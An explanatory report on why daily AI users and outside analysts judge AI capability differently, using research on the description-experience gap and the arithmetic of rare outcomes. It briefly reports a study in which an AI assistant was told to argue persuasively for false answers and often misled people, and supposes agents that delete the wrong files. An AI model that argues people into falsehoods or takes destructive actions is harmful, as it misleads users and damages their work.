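# Why people who use AI and people who study it from outside disagree about what it can do, and which of them is biased

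## What are users and analysts disagreeing about?

People who work with artificial intelligence (AI) every day and people who assess it from papers, test scores and surveys often disagree about what it can do. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of the AI company OpenAI and a former leader of AI work at Tesla, wrote on the social network X that there was "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability" and gave two explanations for it.

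Some of the disagreement arises because many people judge AI by old or free versions. They tried the free tier of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, some time in the previous year, saw it make things up, and based their opinion on that. Karpathy's example was ChatGPT's voice mode, which had become a joke in viral videos for fumbling questions such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) added that voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model, which few users seem to know. When a user asks for the date at which its knowledge ends, it gives April 2024. So in the spring of 2026, two people who both used ChatGPT could have been using models about two years apart.

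The other explanation is that the largest recent gains came in programming, mathematics and research, so even someone who pays $200 a month for the best version may notice little change when using it for search, writing or advice. Karpathy gave a technical reason and a commercial one. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and this works best where a computer can check the output. A computer can run tests on code, but nobody has an equally clear test for an essay. Business customers also pay well for software work, so AI companies put more of their staff on it. As a result, the same company can offer both a voice assistant that gets easy questions wrong and a coding agent (a model that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps on its own) that works for an hour and coherently restructures a whole code base.

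Both explanations put most users on the unimpressed side. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, that more than 50 million of them, or roughly one in eighteen, were paying subscribers, and that far fewer people ran coding agents. Among Americans who use chatbots, looking things up is the most common use.

Karpathy was far from a typical user. In March, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reported how completely he had handed his programming to agents. About six weeks after his April post, he took a job at Anthropic (*OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, Axios, 2026), which makes Claude Code, one of the two products he had singled out for praise. This is no reason to think he was wrong, but both of his explanations account for people who rate AI too low, and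 neither would help identify a heavy user who rates it too high.

A few days after the post, Axios' *The three realities of AI* sorted the public into power users, doubters and resisters. Power users run agents around the clock. Doubters still see glitchy chatbots and do not use the systems' capabilities. Resisters understand AI, think they know where it is going and want no part of it. They are a useful addition because they may agree with power users about every fact and still object. The scheme has no category for someone who uses the best tools daily and finds them inadequate.

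### Users, analysts and people who are both

In this report, a *direct user* is someone whose view of AI rests mainly on using it for their own tasks, and an *outside analyst* is someone whose view rests mainly on papers, test scores, surveys and reports. The same person can be a direct user on one question and an outside analyst on another. Karpathy, for example, was a direct user of coding agents, but he said that his account of what everybody else had tried came from reading his timeline, which is an unusual sample, so on that point he was an outside analyst.

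A direct user sees things that are rarely published, such as how long it takes to find the mistake in a plausible answer, but only for a narrow range of tasks. An analyst can compare hundreds of tasks, but someone else chose them, and the published results may describe a model that its developer has since replaced. People also choose differently when they learn odds by sampling outcomes than when someone tells them the odds, which psychologists call the description-experience gap.

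None of this determines whether users or analysts will be more impressed by AI. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes two characters. A mid-career manager uses AI as a search engine and to write better emails, and does not understand the hype. A data scientist at Anthropic watches new models all day and is sometimes spooked by them. These are composite portraits, not data, but both characters use AI directly, and an analyst who had read the year's test results would probably be more impressed than the manager and less impressed than the data scientist. Users and analysts also disagree partly about the future, and people can differ widely about that while agreeing about what AI can do today. In a survey reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make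 a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

Heavy users can also be sceptics. In October 2025, when Nvidia's chief executive was calling 2025 the year of AI agents, Fortune (2025) reported Karpathy's view that agents were still far from reliable. He had just written nanochat, a small ChatGPT-style system of about 8,000 lines, and had found coding agents "net unhelpful" for it. They did well on boilerplate, the sort of code that is common online, but kept misreading his code because he had not written it in the usual way. By February 2026, he wrote in a post reproduced by Willison that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Both judgements may well have been right when he made them. The first went out of date in about two months, so it matters when a view of AI was formed.

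Some people hold both views at once. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes agents doing things that would get a human fired immediately, and says he responds by starting a thousand more of them. He is partly joking about addiction, but his position is coherent if a bad attempt wastes little and a good one is worth a lot.

### Four questions that pass for one

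"What can AI do?" can mean at least four things: what a system can do at its best, how often it succeeds, how much time it saves, and what the result is worth.

A system's *capability* is what it can do at its best. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions", and the conditions matter a great deal. Analysts usually compare systems on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores depend partly on the model, since a *frontier model*, one of the most capable available at a given date, may pass a test that last year's model fails. They also depend on *elicitation*, the effort someone puts into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, reasoning settings and supporting software. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate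 AI, cites work by the testing organisation METR in which elicitation made much more difference than model version on certain tasks for agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its staff first try a new model on a small practice set, choose the software that will give it tools, and fix spurious failures. They then run the main test, with six attempts at each task. Someone who types one question into a free chatbot has done none of this, so the answer is evidence about free chatbots but not about what AI can do at its best.

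A system's reliability is how often it succeeds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task from two benchmarks, one covering general assistant work such as web research and the other simulated customer service. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Over 24 months of releases, the models became substantially more accurate, but an overall reliability score based on consistency, robustness and predictability rose only a little. The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, and they used only one software set-up for each. Still, the result fits a common complaint from direct users that a system fails at something it could do the day before.

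The *speed gain* is how much faster people finish tasks with AI than without it. Benchmark scores do not measure it, because they leave out the time a person spends writing instructions and checking the output. The cleanest way to measure it is a *randomised controlled trial*, which randomly chooses the people who use AI, or the tasks they use it for, and compares the results with work done without AI. The speed gain also depends on who would otherwise do the work. METR times its tasks on skilled contractors who are new to the project, and warns that someone who knows the code well might need much less time. An agent that completes a two-hour task on METR's scale could therefore save such a person only twenty minutes.

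The *value gain* is how much the result is worth, and it can be entirely unrelated to how much faster the work was done. In June 2026 Karpathy wrote, in another post that Willison collected, that his demand for software was growing now that he could ask for dashboards, explainers and single-use apps. Asking for such an app takes far less time than writing it by hand, but he would not have written most of them by hand, so he would never have spent the hours "saved". The gain is whatever the apps are worth to him, which may be a lot but can't be measured by timing the work.

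### An agent that succeeds one time in five

Suppose a programming task takes a professional eight hours, and a coding agent finishes it correctly in one attempt out of five.

Two programmers can disagree about an agent that succeeds at a task one time in five. One has automatic tests that recognise a correct solution, so she starts ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and she says the agent can do a day's work. Her colleague wants to let the agent change a live system unsupervised, and he says it cannot do the job because it fails four times out of five. They agree about every fact, but she is judging the agent's capability and he is judging its reliability, because that is what matters for the work each of them is doing.

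Rabanser and colleagues make the same point with a far better agent. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes the argument in economic terms. Average performance matters most to users who can easily correct errors, while rare, extreme failures matter to those who can't, so the two groups can rationally prefer different systems even when they agree on which performs better on average.

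Without automatic tests, a person has to read every attempt, and the agent needs five attempts on average to succeed. If checking each attempt takes half an hour, the programmer spends two and a half hours on a task that would take her eight without the agent. If checking takes two hours, she spends ten, two more than without the agent. The break-even point is 96 minutes per attempt. Two users with the same agent and the same task can therefore report opposite effects on their speed simply because one reads code faster.

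"One in five" is ambiguous when it is an average over many tasks. It could mean that the agent has a 20% chance of solving each task, or that it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest. Giving the agent five tries at each task would raise the success rate to 67% in the first case but leave it at 20% in the second. Rabanser and colleagues use a measure of consistency that distinguishes the two. For a task with success rate *p*, it is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks, which gives 0.36 in the first case and 1 in the second. Real agents mix the two patterns. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved about a third, and sometimes solved the rest. Users whose work consists of tasks the agent always solves will report very different results from users whose work consists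 of tasks it never solves, even if they are equally skilled at prompting.

### Bias, bad luck and crossed purposes

*Bias* is error that leans in one direction on average and, unlike random error, does not shrink as more judgements of the same kind are collected. If a user tries the one-in-five agent three times, there is a 51% chance that every attempt fails, so about half of such users will think it useless and the other half will think it better than it is. The average across a hundred of these users will still be close to the true 20%. But if everyone who saw three failures gives up, and a survey reaches only those who carried on, the average success rate in the survey will be about 41%, twice the true rate. Surveying ten thousand of them would only make the wrong figure more precise. This is a *selection effect*, which occurs when the people or tasks observed are not a fair sample of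 the whole. Analysts can be just as consistently wrong in the other direction. A benchmark that gives a model no tools will understate what the model can do with tools, however many questions the benchmark contains.

People are *well calibrated* when their confidence matches how often they are right, so about 80% of the things they are 80% sure of turn out to be true. The user who saw three failures was unlucky in the evidence they saw, but they are badly calibrated because they are now certain that the agent can never do the task.

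Other disagreements involve no error, only different meanings of the same word. In October 2025, Willison had just accepted that 2025 was the year of agents when he heard Karpathy say that agents would take a decade. Karpathy meant something one could hire like an employee or an intern, while Willison meant a model that runs tools in a loop. Willison agreed that Karpathy's kind of agent did not exist, but maintained that his own kind already existed for programming. Because they were describing different things, averaging their answers would not have produced a better estimate.

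Survey results seldom make clear why two groups disagree. Sacher and colleagues found that, among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic staff and 26% of US adults say a task well suited to AI takes a quarter of the time or less when they use it. Anthropic's staff may have more such tasks, or may be thinking of the kind of programming where Karpathy located the gains. They may have better models, since the big laboratories, as VandeHei and Allen note, work with new ones weeks before the public sees them. Or they may overrate what their employer sells. The results fit all three explanations, and asking more people the same question wouldn't show which is right. That would take a trial in which both groups did the same tasks with the same model and someone else timed them.

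## What do experiments on description and experience show?

Researchers cannot use a survey to separate how people learned about AI from everything else that differs between them. Psychologists can isolate the effect of how people learn by studying gambles. The experimenter sets the odds, and so knows exactly what there is to learn, then lets one group read them while another works them out by trial. The two groups make different choices, and researchers have argued about the cause of this description-experience gap for more than twenty years.

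### One gamble, learned in two ways

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reported an experiment on 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read a description of two options on a screen, such as an 80% chance of 4 points or 3 points for sure, and picked one. The other half saw two buttons and knew only that each had its own pattern of payoffs. Pressing a button drew one outcome from the gamble behind it, so a student might see 4, 4, 0, 4 on one side and 3, 3, 3 on the other. No money was at stake in these practice draws. When students felt they had seen enough, they chose one button to play for real money, at two cents a point. Each choice was given to 25 students from each group.

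| Risky option | Safe option | Readers who took the risk | Samplers who took the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for sure | 36% | 72% |

Samplers took more risks than readers in the first and third rows but fewer in the second. The rare outcome was a 20% chance of getting nothing in the first row, a 10% chance of a big win in the second and a 10% chance of a big loss in the third. In each case, samplers chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than its probability warranted. Across all six choices, the two groups' shares differed by 36 percentage points on average. The difference was 52 percentage points in the first row and also when students chose between a 2.5% chance of 32 points and a 25% chance of 3, where 64% of readers but only 12% of samplers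 chose the 2.5% chance.

The readers were biased too, so their choices can't serve as the standard for judging the samplers. According to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risks, people give small stated probabilities too much weight, which would explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance. Expected value (probability times payoff) slightly favours the risky option in the first two rows of the table and the safe one in the third. By that measure, the samplers mostly chose well in the first row and badly in the other two, while most readers chose badly in the first row and well in the third. If this pattern holds for tools, someone who learned about one only by using it would worry too little about a tool that seldom fails and be too dismissive of one that seldom succeeds.

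Researchers also use two other versions of the buttons, which *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) compares. In the partial-feedback version, every press counts towards a person's earnings, and people see only what the button they pressed has paid. This is closer to ordinary life, where people have to put up with an option's results to learn about it, and anyone who drops an option after a bad start never finds out whether it was good. In the full-feedback version, people also see what the other button would have paid. The gap appears in all three versions.

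### How large the gap is

A difference of 36 points on six hand-picked gambles is weak evidence of the gap's typical size. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled the raw data from 80 data sets that used free sampling, with about 45,000 choices from experience and 31,000 from description. Samplers and readers differed by an average of 9.7 percentage points in how often they chose as if the rare outcome deserved little weight, and by 13.4 points in how often prospect theory, with its usual settings, predicted their choices correctly. There were some signs that journals had favoured certain results, but correcting for this did not change the conclusion. Even so, 12 of the 33 data sets that allowed the simpler comparison did not show a gap in the expected direction.

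The size of the gap depended most on whether one option was a sure thing. The gap was about 20 points when one was. When both options were risky, it was about 7.5 points, and it nearly disappeared on the simpler measure. This may be because two risky options can each contain a rare outcome, so neglecting both outcomes has little net effect on the choice. Rarer outcomes produced larger gaps, but only when one option was safe. The gap shrank a little as people worked through more problems, and paying them according to their choices made no detectable difference.

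So the standard finding applies best to choices between a familiar option with a known result and a new option with a small chance of a very good or very bad result. Many real decisions are like this, but with an average difference of ten points, many readers and samplers still agree.

### Missing the rare outcome

People who learn by sampling often never see the rare outcome. If an outcome has probability *p* on each draw, the chance of missing it in *n* independent draws is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 10% outcome and seven draws, this is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

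Seven draws is a realistic number, because the median student in the second gamble in the table drew seven times from the button that could pay 32. Of the 25 students, 18 never saw it pay 32. (The formula would predict 12 if everyone had drawn exactly seven times, but some drew fewer, and the group was probably unlucky too.) As far as those 18 students knew, one button paid 3 and the other paid nothing, so taking the 3 was reasonable. Hertwig and colleagues found that only one of the 19 students who had seen the 32 less often than its odds implied chose the gamble, compared with four of the six who had seen it at least that often. These groups are tiny, but they show how much a choice can depend on which outcomes a person happens to see.

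Later experiments produced samples of similar size. In the data that Wulff and colleagues pooled, people who could sample freely made a median of 20 draws, split between the two options, and in 36% of cases they missed at least one possible outcome. A person needs 29 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a 10% outcome at least once, and 299 draws for a 1% outcome. The number needed is about three divided by the probability.

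Few people collect samples that large, even at work. Hertwig and colleagues gave the example of a childhood vaccine, for which official information at the time put the risk of a seizure at about 1 in 14,000. A parent reads that figure and worries. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children knows the same figure, but has a 93% chance of never having seen a seizure after any of those vaccinations.

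People may stop so early because short-term memory holds only about seven items, or because small samples make choices look easy. Wulff and colleagues calculated the apparent difference between the two options as a share of the better one's average payoff. The median difference was 19% based on the stated odds and about 40% in the samples people had drawn. Someone who has just seen one option do twice as well as the other has little reason to keep sampling, even if the difference is mostly luck.

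Samples are still right on average, as with the users who each tried an agent three times. If a hundred people each draw five times from a gamble with a 10% chance of winning, about 59 of them will see no win. Asking them whether the gamble ever pays would be misleading, because most would say they had never seen it happen, but adding up all their draws would give a good estimate of how often it does. For rare outcomes, it is therefore much better to collect people's records than their conclusions.

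### Recent draws and the decision to stop

People who do see the rare outcome while sampling may still give it too little weight, because they rely most on their latest draws. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half, and found that the earlier half predicted 59% of final choices and the later half 75%. A rare outcome is unlikely to appear in the last few draws, so people who rely on those draws will tend to underweight it even in a long sample.

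Other experiments gave mixed results. Of 21 findings that Wulff and colleagues collected, ten showed this recency effect, nine showed no effect of order, and two showed that early draws counted more. The way sampling ended may explain the mix, because in the raw data recency appeared when people decided for themselves when to stop, but not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. Fading memory is a poor explanation for this difference, since the fixed samples tended to be longer and gave people more to forget.

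People may instead stop sampling when something persuades them. Someone who keeps pressing until one button looks clearly better will finish on the draws that made it look better, so those draws will predict the choice even if the person has forgotten nothing. Wulff and colleagues consider the question open, and they point out that this kind of stopping cannot by itself cause people to underweight rare outcomes. It still matters here because people who try a new tool nearly always decide for themselves when they have seen enough.

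### Is it only sampling error?

Fox and Hadar put the main objection into the title of a 2006 paper, "Decisions from experience = sampling error + prospect theory". On this view, samplers and readers think in the same way but have received different information. Suppose a win with a 10% chance comes up once in a sampler's 20 draws. The observed rate is 5%, and the sampler might overweight it, as a reader would, and treat it as 7%. An experimenter who compares that 7% with the true 10% will conclude that the sampler underweights rare events, although the sampler has overweighted the rate they saw. Fox and Hadar also found that samplers' estimates of the odds closely tracked the frequencies they had seen, so they had not misread their samples.

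If inaccurate samples fully explain the gap between description and experience, it should disappear once the samples are accurate. Hertwig and Erev reviewed several attempts to test this. The gap shrank but did not close when researchers extended the samples to 50 or 100 draws, or arranged the draws to match the true odds. Other researchers gave each reader the exact frequencies that one sampler had seen, a method known as yoking. This closed the gap in one study, but only for small samples in another. Yoking is uninformative, though, when the sampler never saw the rare payoff of 32. The paired reader then has to choose between 3 for sure and nothing for sure. Both will take the 3, and their agreement doesn't show how either handles rare events.

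Wulff and colleagues still found an average gap of 14.8 points in experiments designed to reduce or remove sampling error, with results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. That is higher than the overall average of 9.7, but most experiments in this field offer a choice between a gamble and a sure thing, so it is probably fairer to compare it with the 20-point gap for such choices. The researchers also searched the pooled data for cases where a sampler had, by chance, seen an outcome at close to its true rate. Only six gambles had enough of these cases to examine separately, and a gap remained in five of them.

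Missing information also does not easily explain the full-feedback experiments, where people see both buttons' results on every trial and rare outcomes still have too little influence after a hundred trials. People may be drawing their small samples from memory. Hertwig and Erev describe a contest in which 14 teams tried to predict choices in such experiments. In all the leading models of choice from experience, people recall about five past results from each option and pick the option that did better. Someone who has watched a hundred trials but recalls only five of them will miss a 10% outcome more often than not.

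In *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020) tried to separate the causes in one experiment. They randomly assigned 198 people to five groups, which judged gambles based on decks of 40 coloured cards. One group read the percentages. A second group turned over every card, knew that this was the whole deck, and had a record of the cards on screen while choosing. A third did the same without the record. A fourth turned over every card and had the record, but did not know they had seen the whole deck. The last group was like the fourth but saw only 18 cards, too few to match the true proportions.

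Taken together, the people who turned over cards differed from the readers by 9.35 points, very close to the average that Wulff and colleagues had found. Of the individual changes, only a short sample in which the rare card came up too seldom had a statistically significant effect on these choices, which supports Fox and Hadar on the main cause. But with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects, and every other change also moved choices in the expected direction. A more detailed analysis showed some evidence of a gap between the readers and the people who had seen all the cards but had no record of them.

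Sampling error therefore seems to explain a large part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The size of the remaining gap depends on the type of gamble and on how the experimenter corrects the samples.

### Which group is biased?

Even if the gap is real, the samplers may not be the ones making the mistake. Cubitt and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave each chance from the sure sums of money they would accept in place of a gamble. The median reader treated a stated 2.5% chance of winning £16 as if it were 9.6%. Among people who had turned over the whole deck, the figure was 4.1% for those who could see the record and 1.9% for those who could not. Readers treated a 10% chance as 18.6%, while people who had seen all the cards but had no record treated it as 6.5%. For these small chances, the readers were further from the truth than people with complete experience.

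Wulff and colleagues found a similar result when samples happened to match the true odds. Samplers chose the option with the higher average payoff 69% of the time, and readers 63% of the time. Learning from experience does not seem to be worse than learning from description when people have enough experience. But they often have too little, and they cannot tell from a small sample what is missing from it.

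Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, argue that some of what looks like underweighting may be reasonable even when the sample is perfectly representative, because people who sample outcomes can be less certain of the odds than people who read them. Their example is a manager who can keep an old product that reliably earns $2 million or launch a new one that earns either $12 million or nothing. She has seen five similar launches, of which one succeeded. The old product is worth more on average if the new one's true chance of success is below one in six, since a sixth of $12 million is $2 million. If a report tells her that the chance is exactly 20%, she can be sure that the new product is worth more on average, but she can't be sure of that from five launches. If she begins by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, after one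 success and four failures the probability of each possible rate *θ* is proportional to *θ*(1 − *θ*)⁴, and there is a 26% chance that the true rate is below one in six.

Two experiments, with 214 students and 299 online workers, compared people who were told the odds, people who learned them by sampling, and a third group who saw a record of a sampler's draws but did no sampling themselves. The third group had the sampler's uncertainty without the experience of sampling, and its choices fell between those of the other two. About a third of the gap between those two groups came from having to infer the odds from a sample, and the rest from the experience of sampling. Both shares are imprecise, and the difference between people who sampled and people who saw the record was not statistically significant.

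However, the manager's uncertainty alone does not justify keeping the old product. Under the same assumptions, her average estimate of the new product's chance of success is 2/7, or 29%, which makes the launch worth about $3.4 million on average. If she cares only about the average payoff, she should launch. To justify keeping the old product, she must either dislike uncertain odds or have some reason to think that launches usually fail. Suppose that before seeing these five launches, she had knowledge equivalent to ten earlier launches with one success. Her estimate would then be 2/15, or 13%, the new product would be worth $1.6 million, and she should keep the old one. Whether it is a bias to play down a rare success therefore depends partly on what the person had good reason to believe beforehand. People have such background knowledge in most real choices, but not when they choose between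 buttons in a laboratory.

The experiment by Cubitt and colleagues partly tested the role of certainty, since some people knew that their 40 cards were the whole deck and others did not. Klingebiel and Zhu cite the later journal version as evidence that people respond to even small differences in certainty, but in the 2020 paper the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. This is a weak test of what people do with very small samples, because 40 cards leave much less doubt than five product launches.

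### People who have both sources

Outside the laboratory, people often know one option from experience and another from reading about it. A patient choosing between two medicines may have taken one for years and know the other only from a leaflet. In *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur studied this situation in two experiments, with 219 students in Germany and 248 people online. Some participants read about both options, some sampled both, and some read about one and sampled the other.

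In the mixed group the gap disappeared. People chose as if they overweighted a rare outcome about equally often whether they had read about it or sampled it (51% and 53% in the first experiment, 53% for both in the second). They also showed no reliable preference for sampled or described options. The researchers suggest that comparing a described option directly with a sampled one leads people to put both on a common scale.

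That is encouraging, but the usual gap did not appear in the other two groups either. In the first experiment, samplers gave more weight to rare outcomes than readers did, the reverse of the usual pattern. Most of the choices were between two risky options, where the gap is normally small, and people drew more samples than usual. In a simulation by Tiede and colleagues, the predicted gap in the mixed group was 1.5 points with 20 draws from the sampled option and 4.9 points with five. Direct comparison may help people weigh the evidence they have in the same way, but it cannot show them outcomes that a short sample missed.

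Tiede and colleagues cite several experiments in which people who had both a description and their own samples of the same option relied mainly on the samples. Hertwig and Erev also report that the gap between description and experience persisted when one group received both and the other received only a description. But in an earlier study, people who could choose which kind of information to use preferred the description. Relying on experience does not always make decisions worse. Klingebiel and Zhu cite a 2007 study by Newell and Rakow in which people made better decisions when they saw sample outcomes alongside the stated odds than when they saw only the odds.

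The order of the information also matters. In 2008, Barron, Leider and Stack found that a warning about a rare bad outcome had less effect on people who already had safe experience with the risky option than on people who received the warning at the start.

Some of that resistance may be reasonable. People's earlier good luck should affect how they respond to a warning unless they are certain that it states the true odds. Suppose someone has used a tool 30 times without trouble and then hears that it causes a serious loss in 2% of uses. If the warning is right, the chance of 30 safe uses in a row is 0.98³⁰, or 55%, so a clean record is barely surprising. Someone who would otherwise have thought it equally likely that the warning was right or that there was no risk at all should now think the warning 35% likely to be right. That is still far too high to ignore if the loss is large. After 150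 safe uses, the probability that the warning is right would be about 5%, and the user would have good grounds for doubting it.

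## Does the gap appear when people judge AI from use?

If people judge AI tools the way they judge gambles, direct users will give rare failures too little weight, and outside analysts who read the failure rates will give rare failures too much. Experiments with buttons can't establish this, because AI systems differ from buttons in important ways. Researchers have also run experiments with predictive models and chatbots, and some of the results go against the prediction.

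### A serious fault in 1% of sessions

Suppose an AI agent makes a serious mistake, such as deleting the wrong files, in 1% of sessions, and 1,000 people each run 50 sessions with it. Each person has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing no serious mistakes, so about 605 people will see none, 306 will see one and 89 will see more than one. Nobody will observe the true rate of 1%, because even one mistake in 50 sessions is a rate of 2%.

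A survey of these people could truthfully report either that most users have never had a serious fault or that about 395 in 1,000 have. The two reports would leave very different impressions of the same agent, and neither would give the fault rate. Finding that rate requires pooling the users' records, which would show about 500 faults in 50,000 sessions.

Seeing no faults in 50 sessions also rules out less than people might expect. Even if 5.8% of sessions had a fault, one user in twenty would see none in 50, so by the usual 95% standard, this result is compatible with a fault rate of nearly 6%.

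An analyst who reads the correct rate, 1%, may still react to it too strongly. The typical reader in the card experiment by Cubitt and colleagues treated a 2.5% chance of a prize as if it were almost 10%. Many analysts don't have a rate. They read about one deleted database and can't tell from the report whether such incidents happen once in a hundred sessions or once in a million.

### How AI differs from a button

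The odds on a laboratory button stay the same throughout an experiment, but a developer may replace an AI model while people are using it. If that happens halfway through a user's 50 sessions, only the last 25 are with the current model, and 25 sessions without a fault are compatible with a fault rate of about 11%. The first 25 may make the user more confident, though they are weak evidence about the current model.

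Users also choose what to use AI for. The 1% average could mean that a tenth of tasks go wrong 10% of the time and the rest never do. In that case, people who work only on the safe tasks will never see a fault, while 99.5% of those who work only on the risky tasks will see at least one within 50 sessions. Each group would be right about its own work but badly wrong about the other's. Someone who starts with a mixture and drops whatever goes wrong will see fewer faults over time, and may credit the AI with an improvement that came from their choice of tasks.

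A student who presses a button always sees the payoff, but an AI user often can't tell whether an answer was wrong. If users notice only half of the serious faults, 78% of them will report no serious faults after 50 sessions, compared with 61% if they noticed every fault. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much feedback matters. People answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed some of them with an AI assistant that argued for one of two answers. The assistant was always right for some people and always wrong for others. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people came to accept the right assistant's answers 67% of the time and the wrong one's 21% of the time. When the researchers did not reveal it, people accepted the wrong assistant's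 answers 48% of the time and the right one's 38% of the time.

This is an extreme case because the researchers chose questions that people find hard (students in a pilot got 47% right with two options to choose from) and told the model to argue as persuasively as it could, even for false answers. Most AI mistakes are not deliberately defended in this way. But people often ask AI about things they do not know, and then, as in the study, they do not learn more about its accuracy by using it more unless they have some outside check. A programmer whose tests fail gets that check within minutes, but someone who asks for career advice may never get it.

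The rare event can also be a success. If an AI produces something brilliant in only 1% of sessions, then by the same arithmetic 61% of users will have seen nothing brilliant after 50 sessions. Analysts will have read about the best results, perhaps without learning how many attempts they took. Users will then be too dismissive and analysts too impressed, so the gamble experiments do not imply that users will always be more enthusiastic. As a system improves and failure replaces success as the rare event, its users could go from underrating it to overrating it without changing how they think.

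### When a stated score meets an observed one

People who try an AI system have often seen a test score for it first. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied how that score's influence changes once people have seen the system's results. They asked 1,994 online workers to predict whether people at real speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, the workers saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could change their answer.

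The researchers told some workers that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on "a large data set", and told others nothing about its accuracy. All the workers saw the same predictions on the same 40 cases. Halfway through, each worker saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

Before that screen, workers who had read a high score switched to the model's answer more often than those who had read a low score or none. The stated score explained 6.1% of the variation in how often workers switched before the screen, and 1.4% after it. The effect was still detectable, but the observed results had displaced much of the stated score's influence.

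In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. The stated accuracy still had an effect after people learned that the model had been right on all of the first 20 cases, but had no detectable effect when the model had been right on only 55% of them. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, varied both the stated accuracy and the model's accuracy on the early cases, then gave everyone identical predictions. People followed those predictions more often if the model had done well earlier, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

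Statistically, 20 cases should not have had so much influence, because the researchers had measured the stated scores on 500 people. If a model gets 450 of 500 right and then 16 of 20, its overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.6%. The workers' reaction makes more sense if they suspected that the test data differed from the cases in front of them. That suspicion is often reasonable with AI, although this experiment gave them little reason for it.

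However, this experiment only partly tests learning from experience. The workers did not find out whether each prediction was right. They "observed" accuracy only as another percentage on a screen, so the experiment compares a general description with a local one. It suggests that direct users will discount published scores once they have some results of their own, but not that they will neglect rare faults.

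### Watching a machine make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people did see mistakes one at a time, and experience made them trust the machine less. The first of five studies asked 361 people to play an admissions officer and forecast how well real business students had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model, which the researchers described as sophisticated and the work of "thoughtful analysts", made forecasts from the same information. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, another saw their own forecasts and the results, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

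The model forecast better than people did in all five studies, so everyone should have chosen it, but people who had seen it perform were less likely to. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. People who had seen only their own forecasts had made larger errors than the model, yet they were only slightly less confident in themselves than people who had seen no forecasts (2.47 against 2.70, a difference that could be chance).

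Most people who saw both sets of forecasts saw that the model's were more accurate. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen its forecasts, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison. The result also held when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, and when the task was ranking US states by airline passengers, where people's errors were about twice as large as the model's.

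This is not what we would expect if experience made people complacent about machines, but the model also made frequent mistakes. In the first study, a forecast earned a dollar if it came within five percentiles of the truth. The model would have earned people an average of $1.78 from ten forecasts, so it missed more than four times out of five. Their own forecasts would have earned them $1.38. People who had not seen the model perform had only a flattering description with no error rate, while those who watched it miss repeatedly had good reason to think less of it. Their mistake was to go back to their own forecasts, which missed even more often.

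So some users can be complacent while others overreact. Among the 1,000 users of the agent with a 1% fault rate, the 605 who have seen no fault may trust it too much, while some of the 395 who have seen one may abandon it for a colleague who makes more mistakes. Their average opinion could be about right even though almost everyone's own opinion was too high or too low.

People tend to start out trusting algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had not yet seen their model perform had more confidence in it than in themselves. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), a workshop report, describes eight experiments in which people generally gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. A group of 70 experts also relied less on algorithmic advice than 301 laypeople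 did, because the experts heavily discounted advice from any source. A professional may therefore distrust an AI tool before it has made a mistake.

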